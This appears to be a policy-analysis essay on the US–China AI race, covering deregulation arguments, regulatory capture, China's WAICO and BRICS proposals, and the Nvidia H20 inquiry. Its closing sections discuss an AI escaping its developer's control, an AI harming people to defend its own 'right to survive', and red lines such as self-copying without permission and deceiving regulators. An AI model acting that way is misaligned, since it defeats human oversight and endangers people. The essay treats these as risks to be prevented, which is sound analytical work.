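The formula for the lead, L + (s − f)T, helps show how strongly the race argument counts against different rules. Suppose again that the American lead is six months and China keeps its full pace. If audits and paperwork slow an American laboratory's progress by 2 percent, the lead shrinks by 0.02 × 24, or about half a month, over two years. At 5 percent, it shrinks by 1.2 months. The half-speed slowdown in the earlier example shrank it by 12 months.

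These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how much a serious audit regime would burden a frontier laboratory, but the differences between them are large enough to matter. The race argument is a strong objection to a unilateral slowdown of any length, but a weak one to testing, incident reports or an outside auditor. A 30-day review before release is even less of a burden than it seems, because the company loses a month of sales but can continue its research, using the model internally to build the next one.

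Officials who make the race argument rarely draw this distinction. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", as Abiri quotes him. That phrase applies equally to a requirement to file a disclosure form and to a moratorium.

The other premise is that China is unrestrained. Trump told CBS that "China has no guardrails, by the way", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Taken literally, this is false, because China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require companies to file their algorithms with the state, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values".

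The race argument is stronger when it claims only that Beijing will not accept rules that slow its best laboratories, which is all it needs to claim. There is fair evidence for this. The draft of China's rules would have required licences across the board, but the final text dropped that requirement. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, thinks that Beijing's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. But Beijing could say much the same of Washington, which has no federal law resembling even the softened Chinese rules.

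The objection does not apply to limits that bind both countries. Bessent told CNBC in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA. Trump opposes global rules in general, yet he seems to have accepted this one once China did.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

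David Sacks made the regulatory capture argument long before he used it against Amodei's slowdown. In October 2025, as Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of frightening people into regulation that would benefit it, and blamed the company for state rules that he said were hurting startups. A month later Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by an Anthropic report on hacking that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun thought they were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

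Vance had put the suspicion more politely in Paris, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. The question is sensible, but raising it does not show which of them a particular rule would benefit.

The usual argument is that compliance has a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a law requires audits, security staff and documentation that cost $30 million a year. That is a tenth of a percent of revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion, but half for a startup that brings in $60 million. Vance's example was the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. He said smaller firms faced endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some blocked European users. He gave no figures, but one would expect this effect from a rule that applies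 to companies of every size.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting smaller companies. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal bases its exemption on training compute and on revenue or research spending. For a company at its revenue threshold of $500 million, the same $30 million would be 6 percent of revenue, which would hurt the company without closing it. Critics can answer that later governments may lower the threshold, or that each state will set its own. These fears about future rules are reasonable, but they do not show that a law with a high threshold would ruin startups.

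Developers of open-weight models cannot follow some safety rules at all, such as a duty to monitor how people use a model or to withdraw it when something goes wrong. Exempting small firms would not solve this, because the startups that depend on open-weight models usually get them from much larger developers. A law could therefore ban open weights in effect without mentioning them, even if, as Amodei says, Anthropic has never asked for a ban.

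Startups and their investors would lose a cheap source of AI if a rule made open-weight models disappear, whatever the reason for the rule. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, said in October 2025 that his team had moved much of its work to Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, because it was far cheaper than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. He had also backed Groq, the chip company that was running Kimi K2 for him.

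However, the loudest corporate opponents of limits on open weights are large companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Meta has given models away, and Microsoft rents out the computers that run other people's models. Google asked Washington in March 2025 to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned the same month that state rules could undermine national security, as Abiri recounts. The largest companies therefore want different things. The capture argument works better as a claim about companies that sell access to closed models, but its proponents still have to explain why OpenAI and Google asked for fewer state rules. Perhaps the two companies would accept a single federal rule that they could help write, though startups would also prefer one set of rules to fifty.

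LeCun's version also depends on his doubt that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence, which is why he sees little danger for a rule to prevent. If the danger is real, a rule can be worth having even if it enriches an incumbent. Drug safety rules favour large pharmaceutical companies, but few people would abolish them for that reason.

The White House Accord fits the capture argument well. Six large companies signed it and will meet to set the industry's standards, which Congress may later write into law. Someone worried about incumbents drafting the rules should worry about the accord at least as much as about a statute that Congress debates in public.

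The race and capture arguments also conflict over open weights. A Chinese laboratory can download an American open-weight model on the day of its release, so publication gives away part of the lead that the race argument aims to protect. The Action Plan supports open weights on the grounds that they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 letter that China would steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mostly deprive American startups and universities. His argument depends on American companies being bad at protecting their secrets, and it gets weaker as their security improves. Publishing only models well behind the frontier would address much of both concerns, but startups would then always have second-best models.

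### Whether removing safeguards weakens security

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts the goal of national security but argues that deregulation defeats it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that moving a month faster always does more for security than oversight would have. He sums up the plan as "win first, tidy up later" and says it makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules noticeably slow development, and winning adds more security than racing without safeguards removes.

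To judge whether the American lead lasts, Abiri points to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model on the site fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China in that period and almost twelve times as much private investment. Abiri thinks the advantage shrank because of cheaper training methods, published models, security breaches and researchers changing jobs.

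These figures probably exaggerate how much the gap closed. When two models both approach full marks on a test, the difference between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still well ahead on harder work. American models still led by about half a year in 2026. A lead of that size seems to last as long as American laboratories keep advancing, but it has not become the permanent advantage that some officials hope for.

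His argument that rules do not slow innovation is weaker. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. But clean-air rules create demand for electric cars, and it is not obvious what new product model audits would create demand for. He may not need this argument to defend light rules, because if an audit delays development by only half a month over two years, it can still be worthwhile.

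Abiri's central claim is that deregulation makes a country less secure. In the near term, it removes the disclosure duties and liability that discourage cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, it removes the checks that stop a model from helping a small group build a biological weapon, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In the long run, it leaves governments without the means to keep very powerful AI under control. Rivals get the same capabilities some months later, so the country gains only a temporary advantage, while the danger remains.

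Abiri thinks a country that drops its safeguards harms itself even if its rival keeps them. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other does, and only an agreement can stop them. His claim therefore goes further than saying that everyone would be better off if everyone regulated. If he is right, the United States should regulate without waiting for China, and the race argument fails even where its premises about China are correct.

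The Hugging Face attack supports him, since a bigger American lead over China would not have protected anyone from it.

The best reply is that even a short lead can matter a great deal. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview first, as Anthropic asked its readers to imagine, American software makers might have learned of the flaws in their products from an attacker. A defender of the race argument can add that American safeguards apply only to American models. If a Chinese open-weight model with the same abilities appears six months later, the rule will have provided six months of protection and may have lost the United States its lead.

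The reply rebuts Abiri's suggestion that a lead of a few months is hardly worth having, but it gives much weaker support to deregulation. Mythos Preview gave defenders time because Anthropic held it back, which a safeguard on release would require and a company in a hurry might not do. Six months of protection is also worth having if people use it to fix software or screen DNA orders. Abiri therefore makes a convincing case against removing safeguards that impose little burden, but has not disproved the claim that a long unilateral slowdown would leave the United States less secure.

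### One premise, two policies

People who say that China is close behind tend to draw one of two conclusions. Amodei argues that Washington should keep chips from China, while Cruz and Vance argue that it should avoid imposing rules on American developers. The Action Plan calls for both stricter enforcement of chip export controls and fewer regulations at home.

Chip controls and deregulation are consistent with each other. In the formula, chip controls lower f, the follower's speed, and deregulation raises s, the leader's speed. The lead depends only on the difference between the two, so slowing China by 5 percent protects the lead as much as speeding up America by 5 percent. Either step seems more valuable the closer China is.

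For the same reason, the premise doesn't determine which policy to choose. If chip controls slow a rival by 5 percent, a country can adopt domestic rules that give up 5 percent of its own progress to safety work and keep the same lead. Amodei makes this case for the controls. An administration that tightened the controls and rejected the rules would use all of the gain to widen the lead and none of it for safety.

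Some people, including Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, think China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. If so, the race argument against domestic rules mostly disappears, and chip controls become somewhat less urgent.

Those who do accept this argument must also apply it to trade. Washington has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China. If those chips make Chinese laboratories 5 percent faster, they shrink the American lead as much as a safety law that makes American laboratories 5 percent slower, without any gain in safety.

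## The case that Chinese AI governance is industrial policy

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It promised international cooperation, help for poorer countries and freely shared technology. Many American and European analysts think this plan and later Chinese proposals are meant to win foreign customers for Chinese companies and give China more say over the world's technical rules. The Italian newspaper La Verità expressed this suspicion in the headline *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe stays behind").

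### One plan for the world and one for home

The global plan gives little detail. It calls for countries to use AI in manufacturing, health care and farming, and to make open-source products work better with one another. (In these Chinese texts, "open source" covers both open-weight models and ordinary software.) It also calls for timely risk assessments, testing, emergency response and ways of tracing problems. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* finds the safety passages vaguer than those in the American plan, which names specific hazards and the agencies responsible for evaluating them. It also notes that China issued its plan through the conference rather than directly through the government, which makes the plan a better guide to the direction of policy than to what any official must do.

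"AI Plus" is the domestic counterpart, a programme to bring AI into ordinary industries and public services. In August 2025, China's State Council issued guidelines that aim for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The guidelines also call for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

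AI Plus is industrial policy, and Chinese officials present it as such. The global plan also encourages other countries to look for "AI Plus" uses of their own.

However, Just Security finds that the American and Chinese plans have much the same aims, which are to speed up AI adoption at home, promote AI exports and open models, and manage risks without slowing development. If these aims make the Chinese plan industrial policy, the same is true of the American one. But Washington intends to favour allies in its exports, while Beijing says its offer is open to everyone.

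### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia sent senior officials, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also attended.

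More countries joined over the summer. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). By November there were 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original signatories. China has reportedly invited the European Commission to join, but the EU had already joined Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain group, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*.

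Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. It limits the organization to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

1. Match supply and demand for AI among its members.
2. Help members build the skills and capacity to use AI.
3. Align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.
4. Encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem.
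5. Promote global governance of AI in step with the United Nations.
6. Cooperate with other international organizations.

None of these functions involves inspecting laboratories, testing models before release or limiting what anyone may build. Dealing with AI's risks together is one of the organization's four stated purposes, but the agreement mostly sets up a body for trade, training and standards. It contains little to address accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

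The first function best supports the industrial-policy reading. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology, while China has by far the largest AI industry among them. If a ministry in Zambia tells the platform it needs a model for tax records, the supplier will probably be Chinese. The organization's financial rules also allow it to accept money from companies and earn revenue from cooperative projects.

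China does not formally control the organization, though. Its Council must seek consensus, and if it can't reach one, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Council must also approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organization's aims. China's influence is more likely to come from its position as host and main supplier. Members could vote freely on a technical standard and still choose the Chinese one because their equipment already follows it. SESEC asks, without answering, whether the organization will produce real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

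It is too early to answer from experience. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. Brasil de Fato reported on 9 November, in *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), that China was the first country to ratify it. The Russian site Klerk reported in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November.

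### Xi's offer to BRICS

Xi Jinping made the commercial side of the offer clearer at the BRICS summit in New Delhi. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, Xi said China would lead the creation of a BRICS open-source AI community, which would include joint work on large language models and training courses. His other four proposals were a partnership of special economic zones, a shared cloud platform, Chinese help with building smart factories and writing manufacturing standards, and an alliance to train engineers and recognise one another's qualifications. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα προτείνει κοινότητα ανοικτού κώδικα AI στους BRICS* (2026), the fullest account of the speech, notes that Xi left out the international debate about AI's safety risks.

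The proposals cover the models, the computers that run them, the factories that use them, the standards for those factories and the engineers who maintain them. Together they are close to a complete export strategy. But Xi presented them as economic cooperation, so safety can't be a pretext for them. The previous day he had called one of his ideas the "Brics Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Empowering New Industrialisation", according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026).

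### From free models to paying customers

Giving away a model that cost millions of dollars to train seems a strange way to build an industry. The idea is that users of the free model will later pay for other things. For a small software company in Kenya, say, it could work like this:

1. The company downloads a Chinese open-weight model because it is free and good enough, then trains it further on Swahili customer calls.
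2. Its programmers build their product around that model and learn its quirks, so switching to another would take time and money.
3. The product grows and needs more computers than the company owns. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and also rents out computing power, so it can offer a version that works immediately.
4. The cloud provider has to fill its data centres with chips. If Chinese developers tune their models to run well on Huawei's processors, a Chinese provider can use those instead of Nvidia's.
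5. Once thousands of products share the same formats, tests and connections, a standards committee has good reason to adopt them, and companies that already comply gain a head start.

One of these steps does not reliably lead to the next. A company can run Qwen on a rented American server with Nvidia chips and never pay anyone in China. Chamath Palihapitiya's team similarly ran Kimi K2 on chips from Groq, an American company. Google made money from Android, its free phone software, partly because phone makers also wanted its app store and other services, which it could license on its own terms. Chinese model developers do not yet have anything as hard to replace.

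There is good evidence that people use the free models. Chinese models lead American ones in downloads on Hugging Face. Jin and colleagues searched scientific papers for the names of open models and found that American and Chinese researchers mentioned the Chinese ones at broadly similar rates. American patents, however, often named Llama, ChatGPT or Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models without admitting it in legal documents. This is plausible, but companies may also avoid the models in commercial products.

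There is much less evidence for the later steps. Download counts do not measure server rentals or chip purchases, and Jin and colleagues studied adoption mainly in the United States and China rather than in the developing countries Xi was addressing. Some Chinese companies are trying to connect the steps. In an article published by the Fujian Provincial People's Government (2025), an executive whose company was helping to build smart factories in Brazil and Egypt said the company would promote "international alignment of AI and 6G standards" with BRICS partners. Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many chips to train large models, at the same 2026 conference where Xi promoted WAICO. These examples show that Chinese companies want the business, but they do not show that free models are bringing it to them.

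### The inquiry into Nvidia's H20

China's treatment of Nvidia is a better test of hidden motives, because officials gave a security reason for a measure that helped domestic companies. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip remotely.

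The regulator mentioned American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and claimed that American experts thought Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. It offered no technical evidence of a flaw when it announced the inquiry, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Officials then began steering buyers away from Nvidia. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they were discouraging the use of H20s, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new data centres built with state money would have to use only Chinese chips.

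The security concern was reasonable even without a proven flaw. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips, and a government can reasonably worry about a tracking feature before a foreign supplier installs it. American officials kept Huawei equipment out of telephone networks for much the same reason.

The timing fits both the industrial and the security explanation. Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China since 2024, but the regulator acted about two weeks after Washington agreed to let sales resume, which favours the industrial explanation because Chinese chipmakers were about to face a strong competitor again. But the American bill that could have raised security concerns was only two months old. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had also said in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted"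 to American technology, a remark that offended Chinese leaders, according to the Financial Times. It would have given officials worried about security and officials protecting industry the same reason to discourage purchases.

The scope of the guidance is more revealing because it went beyond the danger the regulator first named. That danger could justify keeping the H20 out of government systems, but not excluding every foreign chip from state-funded data centres, since a flaw in the H20 is not evidence of one in AMD or Intel processors. The wider rule fits Chen Yixin's concern about being cut off from foreign technology, but that concern would justify favouring Chinese chips even without any claim of a backdoor.

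Chinese AI developers were short of computing power and lost access to chips they wanted. This shows that Beijing was serious, but not what its motive was, since a government might accept slower AI development either to avoid sabotage or to build up a chip industry.

Chinese chipmakers did benefit. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 fiscal year it was effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre computing, and that its absence had helped competitors build larger customer and developer bases, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Nvidia wants fewer restrictions, so it has an interest in saying that its absence helps competitors. American controls also contributed to the result, so the Chinese guidance was not the only cause.

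### Whether American controls produced the open models

American export controls may have encouraged China's open-weight strategy, which now worries American officials. If Chinese developers cannot buy enough good chips and might lose access to American models, they have more reason to develop models that anyone can run locally, adapt and improve. In an earlier case, American restrictions cut Huawei off from parts of Android, and an open operating system called OpenHarmony then reduced the company's dependence on software that others controlled.

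Jin and colleagues tried to measure this effect on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted how often people copied projects related to language models around four American policy dates between August 2022 and December 2024, including three rounds of chip controls. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among users they associated with China, or about one extra copy for every seven projects, and by 0.012 among users they associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the controls that directly restricted advanced chips.

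This evidence is suggestive but weak. The researchers did not know where the users lived, so they inferred it from the time of day. They counted activity up to and including hour 17 as Chinese and later activity as American. If those hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's records normally use, the "Chinese" group also includes most of the working day in India, Africa and Europe. DeepSeek also released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last set of controls, and a popular new model would increase copying with or without the controls.

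They also found that Chinese researchers published more papers on saving computing power, relative to Americans, after the 2022 controls. Scarce computing power is a natural explanation, but the comparison uses numbers of papers rather than shares, so the rapid growth of Chinese AI research as a whole would also raise the figure. The researchers who made the comparison claim only an association.

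Chinese support for open source began before the 2022 chip controls. The government encouraged open innovation in its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 and promoted open-source communities in the five-year plan it adopted in 2021. Openness also made commercial sense. A company that trails the leaders can't charge much for its model, but it can gain users by giving the model away. Meta did this with Llama, even though export controls didn't stop it from buying chips.

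The controls therefore probably strengthened a strategy that China would have pursued anyway, though nobody has shown by how much. If the effect was large, supporters of the controls should count it as a drawback, because Amodei and others consider open-weight models harder to make safe than closed ones.

### China's answer and how developing countries received it

Chinese officials argue that the main injustice in AI is exclusion. Most countries lack the chips, data centres and trained people to build their own systems, and American companies can decide who gets access to the best systems. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi said AI should not be one country's solo but a symphony of international cooperation, and he objected to stretching the idea of national security to cover it. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years.

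Open weights address part of this problem. The supplier of a closed model can raise the price, change the model or cut off a country, perhaps on a government's orders. Once a ministry has downloaded an open model, nobody can take its copy back, and several companies can compete to run it. This benefits the user even if a Chinese company released the model to gain market share.

The advantage is smaller for the rest of Xi's offer. A country that runs its services on a Chinese-led cloud depends on the cloud's operator, even if the models are open. China also reserves the right to withhold some technology. The global plan promises to share only "non-sensitive" resources, and a social media account that often signals official thinking has said China should restrict access to the most powerful features of AI models, according to The Business Times' *Xi pitches China-led open-source AI ecosystem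 at Brics summit amid US rivalry*.

Chinese officials also say that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. WAICO fits this principle awkwardly because, as the Chinese financial news service Caixin Global (2026) points out, it operates outside the UN system. Beijing's defenders can reply that WAICO is supposed to support the UN's work and that Guterres welcomed it. He said at the conference that AI could not be "governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Magliveras adds that the UN has produced no binding rules on AI and is not discussing a treaty. He thinks WAICO could fill that gap and carry its own rules into UN debates, which would both serve China's stated aim and increase its influence.

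Developing countries were asking for access before China made its offer. In a July 2025 statement, BRICS leaders called for AI governance that would respect sovereignty and meet the needs of the Global South. The governments that joined WAICO could presumably see China's interest in it, and some have clear interests of their own. Iran, which is under American sanctions, used WAICO's first summit to ask for affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) describes Brazil's membership as a hedge between the United States and China.

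Signing commits a country to little, since members can buy AI from anyone and leave with a year's notice. A better measure of support would be whether they pay for the organization's projects and adopt its standards.

The larger emerging economies have been cautious. Seven of the 11 BRICS members appear on SESEC's list of WAICO members, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not. The declaration BRICS leaders issued in New Delhi supports wider access to AI but does not mention Xi's open-source community or cloud platform, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. India also wants cheap AI for developing countries, but it is spending public money on its own models and computing power to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and can put the proposals to the group again.

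## The case that the risks are shared and the race makes them worse

Some researchers think American and Chinese officials should worry less about each other and more about dangers that could hurt both countries. An AI system that escapes its developer's control can attack computers anywhere, and a terrorist can misuse a model from either country. These researchers think mutual suspicion is the main obstacle to managing these dangers, because each government hurries when it thinks the other is hurrying.

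### How suspicion can cause a race

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung make this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They say a country that races to build superintelligence (in the older sense of the word) might lose the race, provoke a war, or build an AI that escapes human control.

A war could begin with a miscalculation, because governments can count a rival's planes and missiles but can't reliably measure its AI, and each side might expect to win. Military AI would also leave commanders less time to think in a crisis. The three researchers see reasons to doubt that either country would deliberately attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, partly because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack becomes more likely if a government can see that its rival's AI is rapidly improving itself.

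A race makes loss of control more likely because it takes time and money from alignment research, encourages secrecy and tempts developers to loosen restraints. The least cautious developer may also set the level of risk for everyone. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would not bind a careless laboratory elsewhere, though for now few laboratories outside the two countries have enough compute to build the strongest models.

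A simple calculation shows when suspicion matters. Suppose two countries can each develop AI carefully or hurry. A country scores 100 if it wins the race, 0 if its rival wins and −100 if a disaster harms both. When both are careful, the chance of disaster is 5 percent, and each is equally likely to win if they avoid it. When only one hurries, the chance of disaster rises to 25 percent, but the country that hurries has an 80 percent chance of winning if they avoid it. When both hurry, the chance of disaster is 35 percent, and each is again equally likely to win if they avoid it.

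If both are careful, each country's average score is 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100, or 42.5. The table gives one country's average score in all four cases.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 42.5 | −10 |
| Country hurries | 35 | −2.5 |

Each country does best by doing what its rival does. Both would prefer that both be careful, but each will hurry if it believes, even wrongly, that the other is hurrying.

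These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If a disaster would lose a country fewer than 62.5 points, the country gains by hurrying whatever its rival does, so reassurance is useless and only an enforceable agreement would help. If it would lose more than 175 points, the country should be careful whatever its rival does, and it needs no agreement. Suspicion is the chief obstacle only when the loss falls between those two figures. Some arguments about whether to trust China may therefore be arguments about how bad a disaster would be.

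Rendall and his colleagues suggest sharing safety research even if the two governments agree on nothing else. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to align one has good reason to publish the method. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The researchers would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

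### Who built the story of a race

If a false belief can start a race, it matters where the belief came from. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence is mostly untrue and that almost all of it was created and spread by American actors.

There is plenty of evidence that Americans spread the race story. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that America had to win "the AI War". Transformer, whose history of the race story draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, also found that OpenAI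 mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules.

Many of these people stood to gain. Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. He then started an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests, would let China take the lead. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support. But Transformer accepts that some of these people believed their own warnings.

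It is harder to settle whether the story is true. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a giant state project to build it. The government was mainly trying to get companies to use AI.

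Other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Transformer, the AI Plus programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's compute, which a serious state effort would require. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread widely and did not give one country a decisive weapon. Rendall and his colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research.

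Some evidence contradicts Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026 after his article with Loke, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Amadori and colleagues note that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and that Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. Transformer plays down these ambitions by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a startup, and a comparison with Alibaba would probably show a smaller gap.

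China's restraint may also reflect limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, Beijing might adopt the American strategy once it had enough of both. A secret programme would also not appear in public documents, though the chips and electricity for a very large one would be hard to hide.

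People in Washington also mean different things by "the race." Many Biden officials worried about who would reach AGI first. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. China is plainly competing in this race for customers, as its offers to developing countries show. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim applies only to the race to superintelligence.

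The claim holds up well as an account of who spread the story in the United States, but "almost entirely" seems too strong now that Chinese executives and planners also talk about AGI. It was a fair description of Chinese government policy in 2025, but is somewhat less certain since the new five-year plan. A Chinese laboratory six months behind could also build something dangerous even if no one in Beijing had decided to race.

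But talk of a race can itself do harm. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, attended the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, just as the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening statement, that the United States was in a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how describing AI development as a race could help to start one.

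### What experts in both countries fear

Cooperation would be difficult if Chinese and American experts feared different things. In 2024 Wasil and Durgin compared public statements by prominent people in the two countries. They began with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, used it to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched for statements containing these terms. They searched for American statements in a similar way, and in both countries they gave priority to officials, senior academics and experts likely to advise policymakers.

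People in both countries have expressed the same fears. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Bingxing, who helped build China's internet censorship system, warned of AI that would harm people to defend its own "right to survive". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. In the United States, Amodei told senators that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards could threaten humanity as a whole. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

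Wasil and Durgin did not claim to measure how common these views were. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were bound to find people in both countries who took those risks seriously. Their study shows that some influential people in China worry about losing control of AI, but not that such people are typical or that Xi listens to them.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, used a method that could more easily have revealed disagreement. They read 44 government and company documents line by line in the original languages, labelled each relevant passage by the risk or type of rule it discussed, and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. They found strong or moderate overlap on the need for transparent algorithms and reliable systems, on consulting many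 groups, and on using AI to improve safety.

This is better evidence of common ground, though mostly on matters less dramatic than extinction. It also has weaknesses. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the researchers settled disagreements about labels by discussion, without measuring how often they agreed. They finished the analysis in June 2024, and an important part of the American material was Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked.

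Scientists from the two countries have gone further in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. Participants include two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao. In 2023 they called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed red lines, and any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. In a statement issued in Beijing in 2024, they named some of these lines, which an AI would cross, for example, by copying itself without permission, deceiving regulators or substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction.

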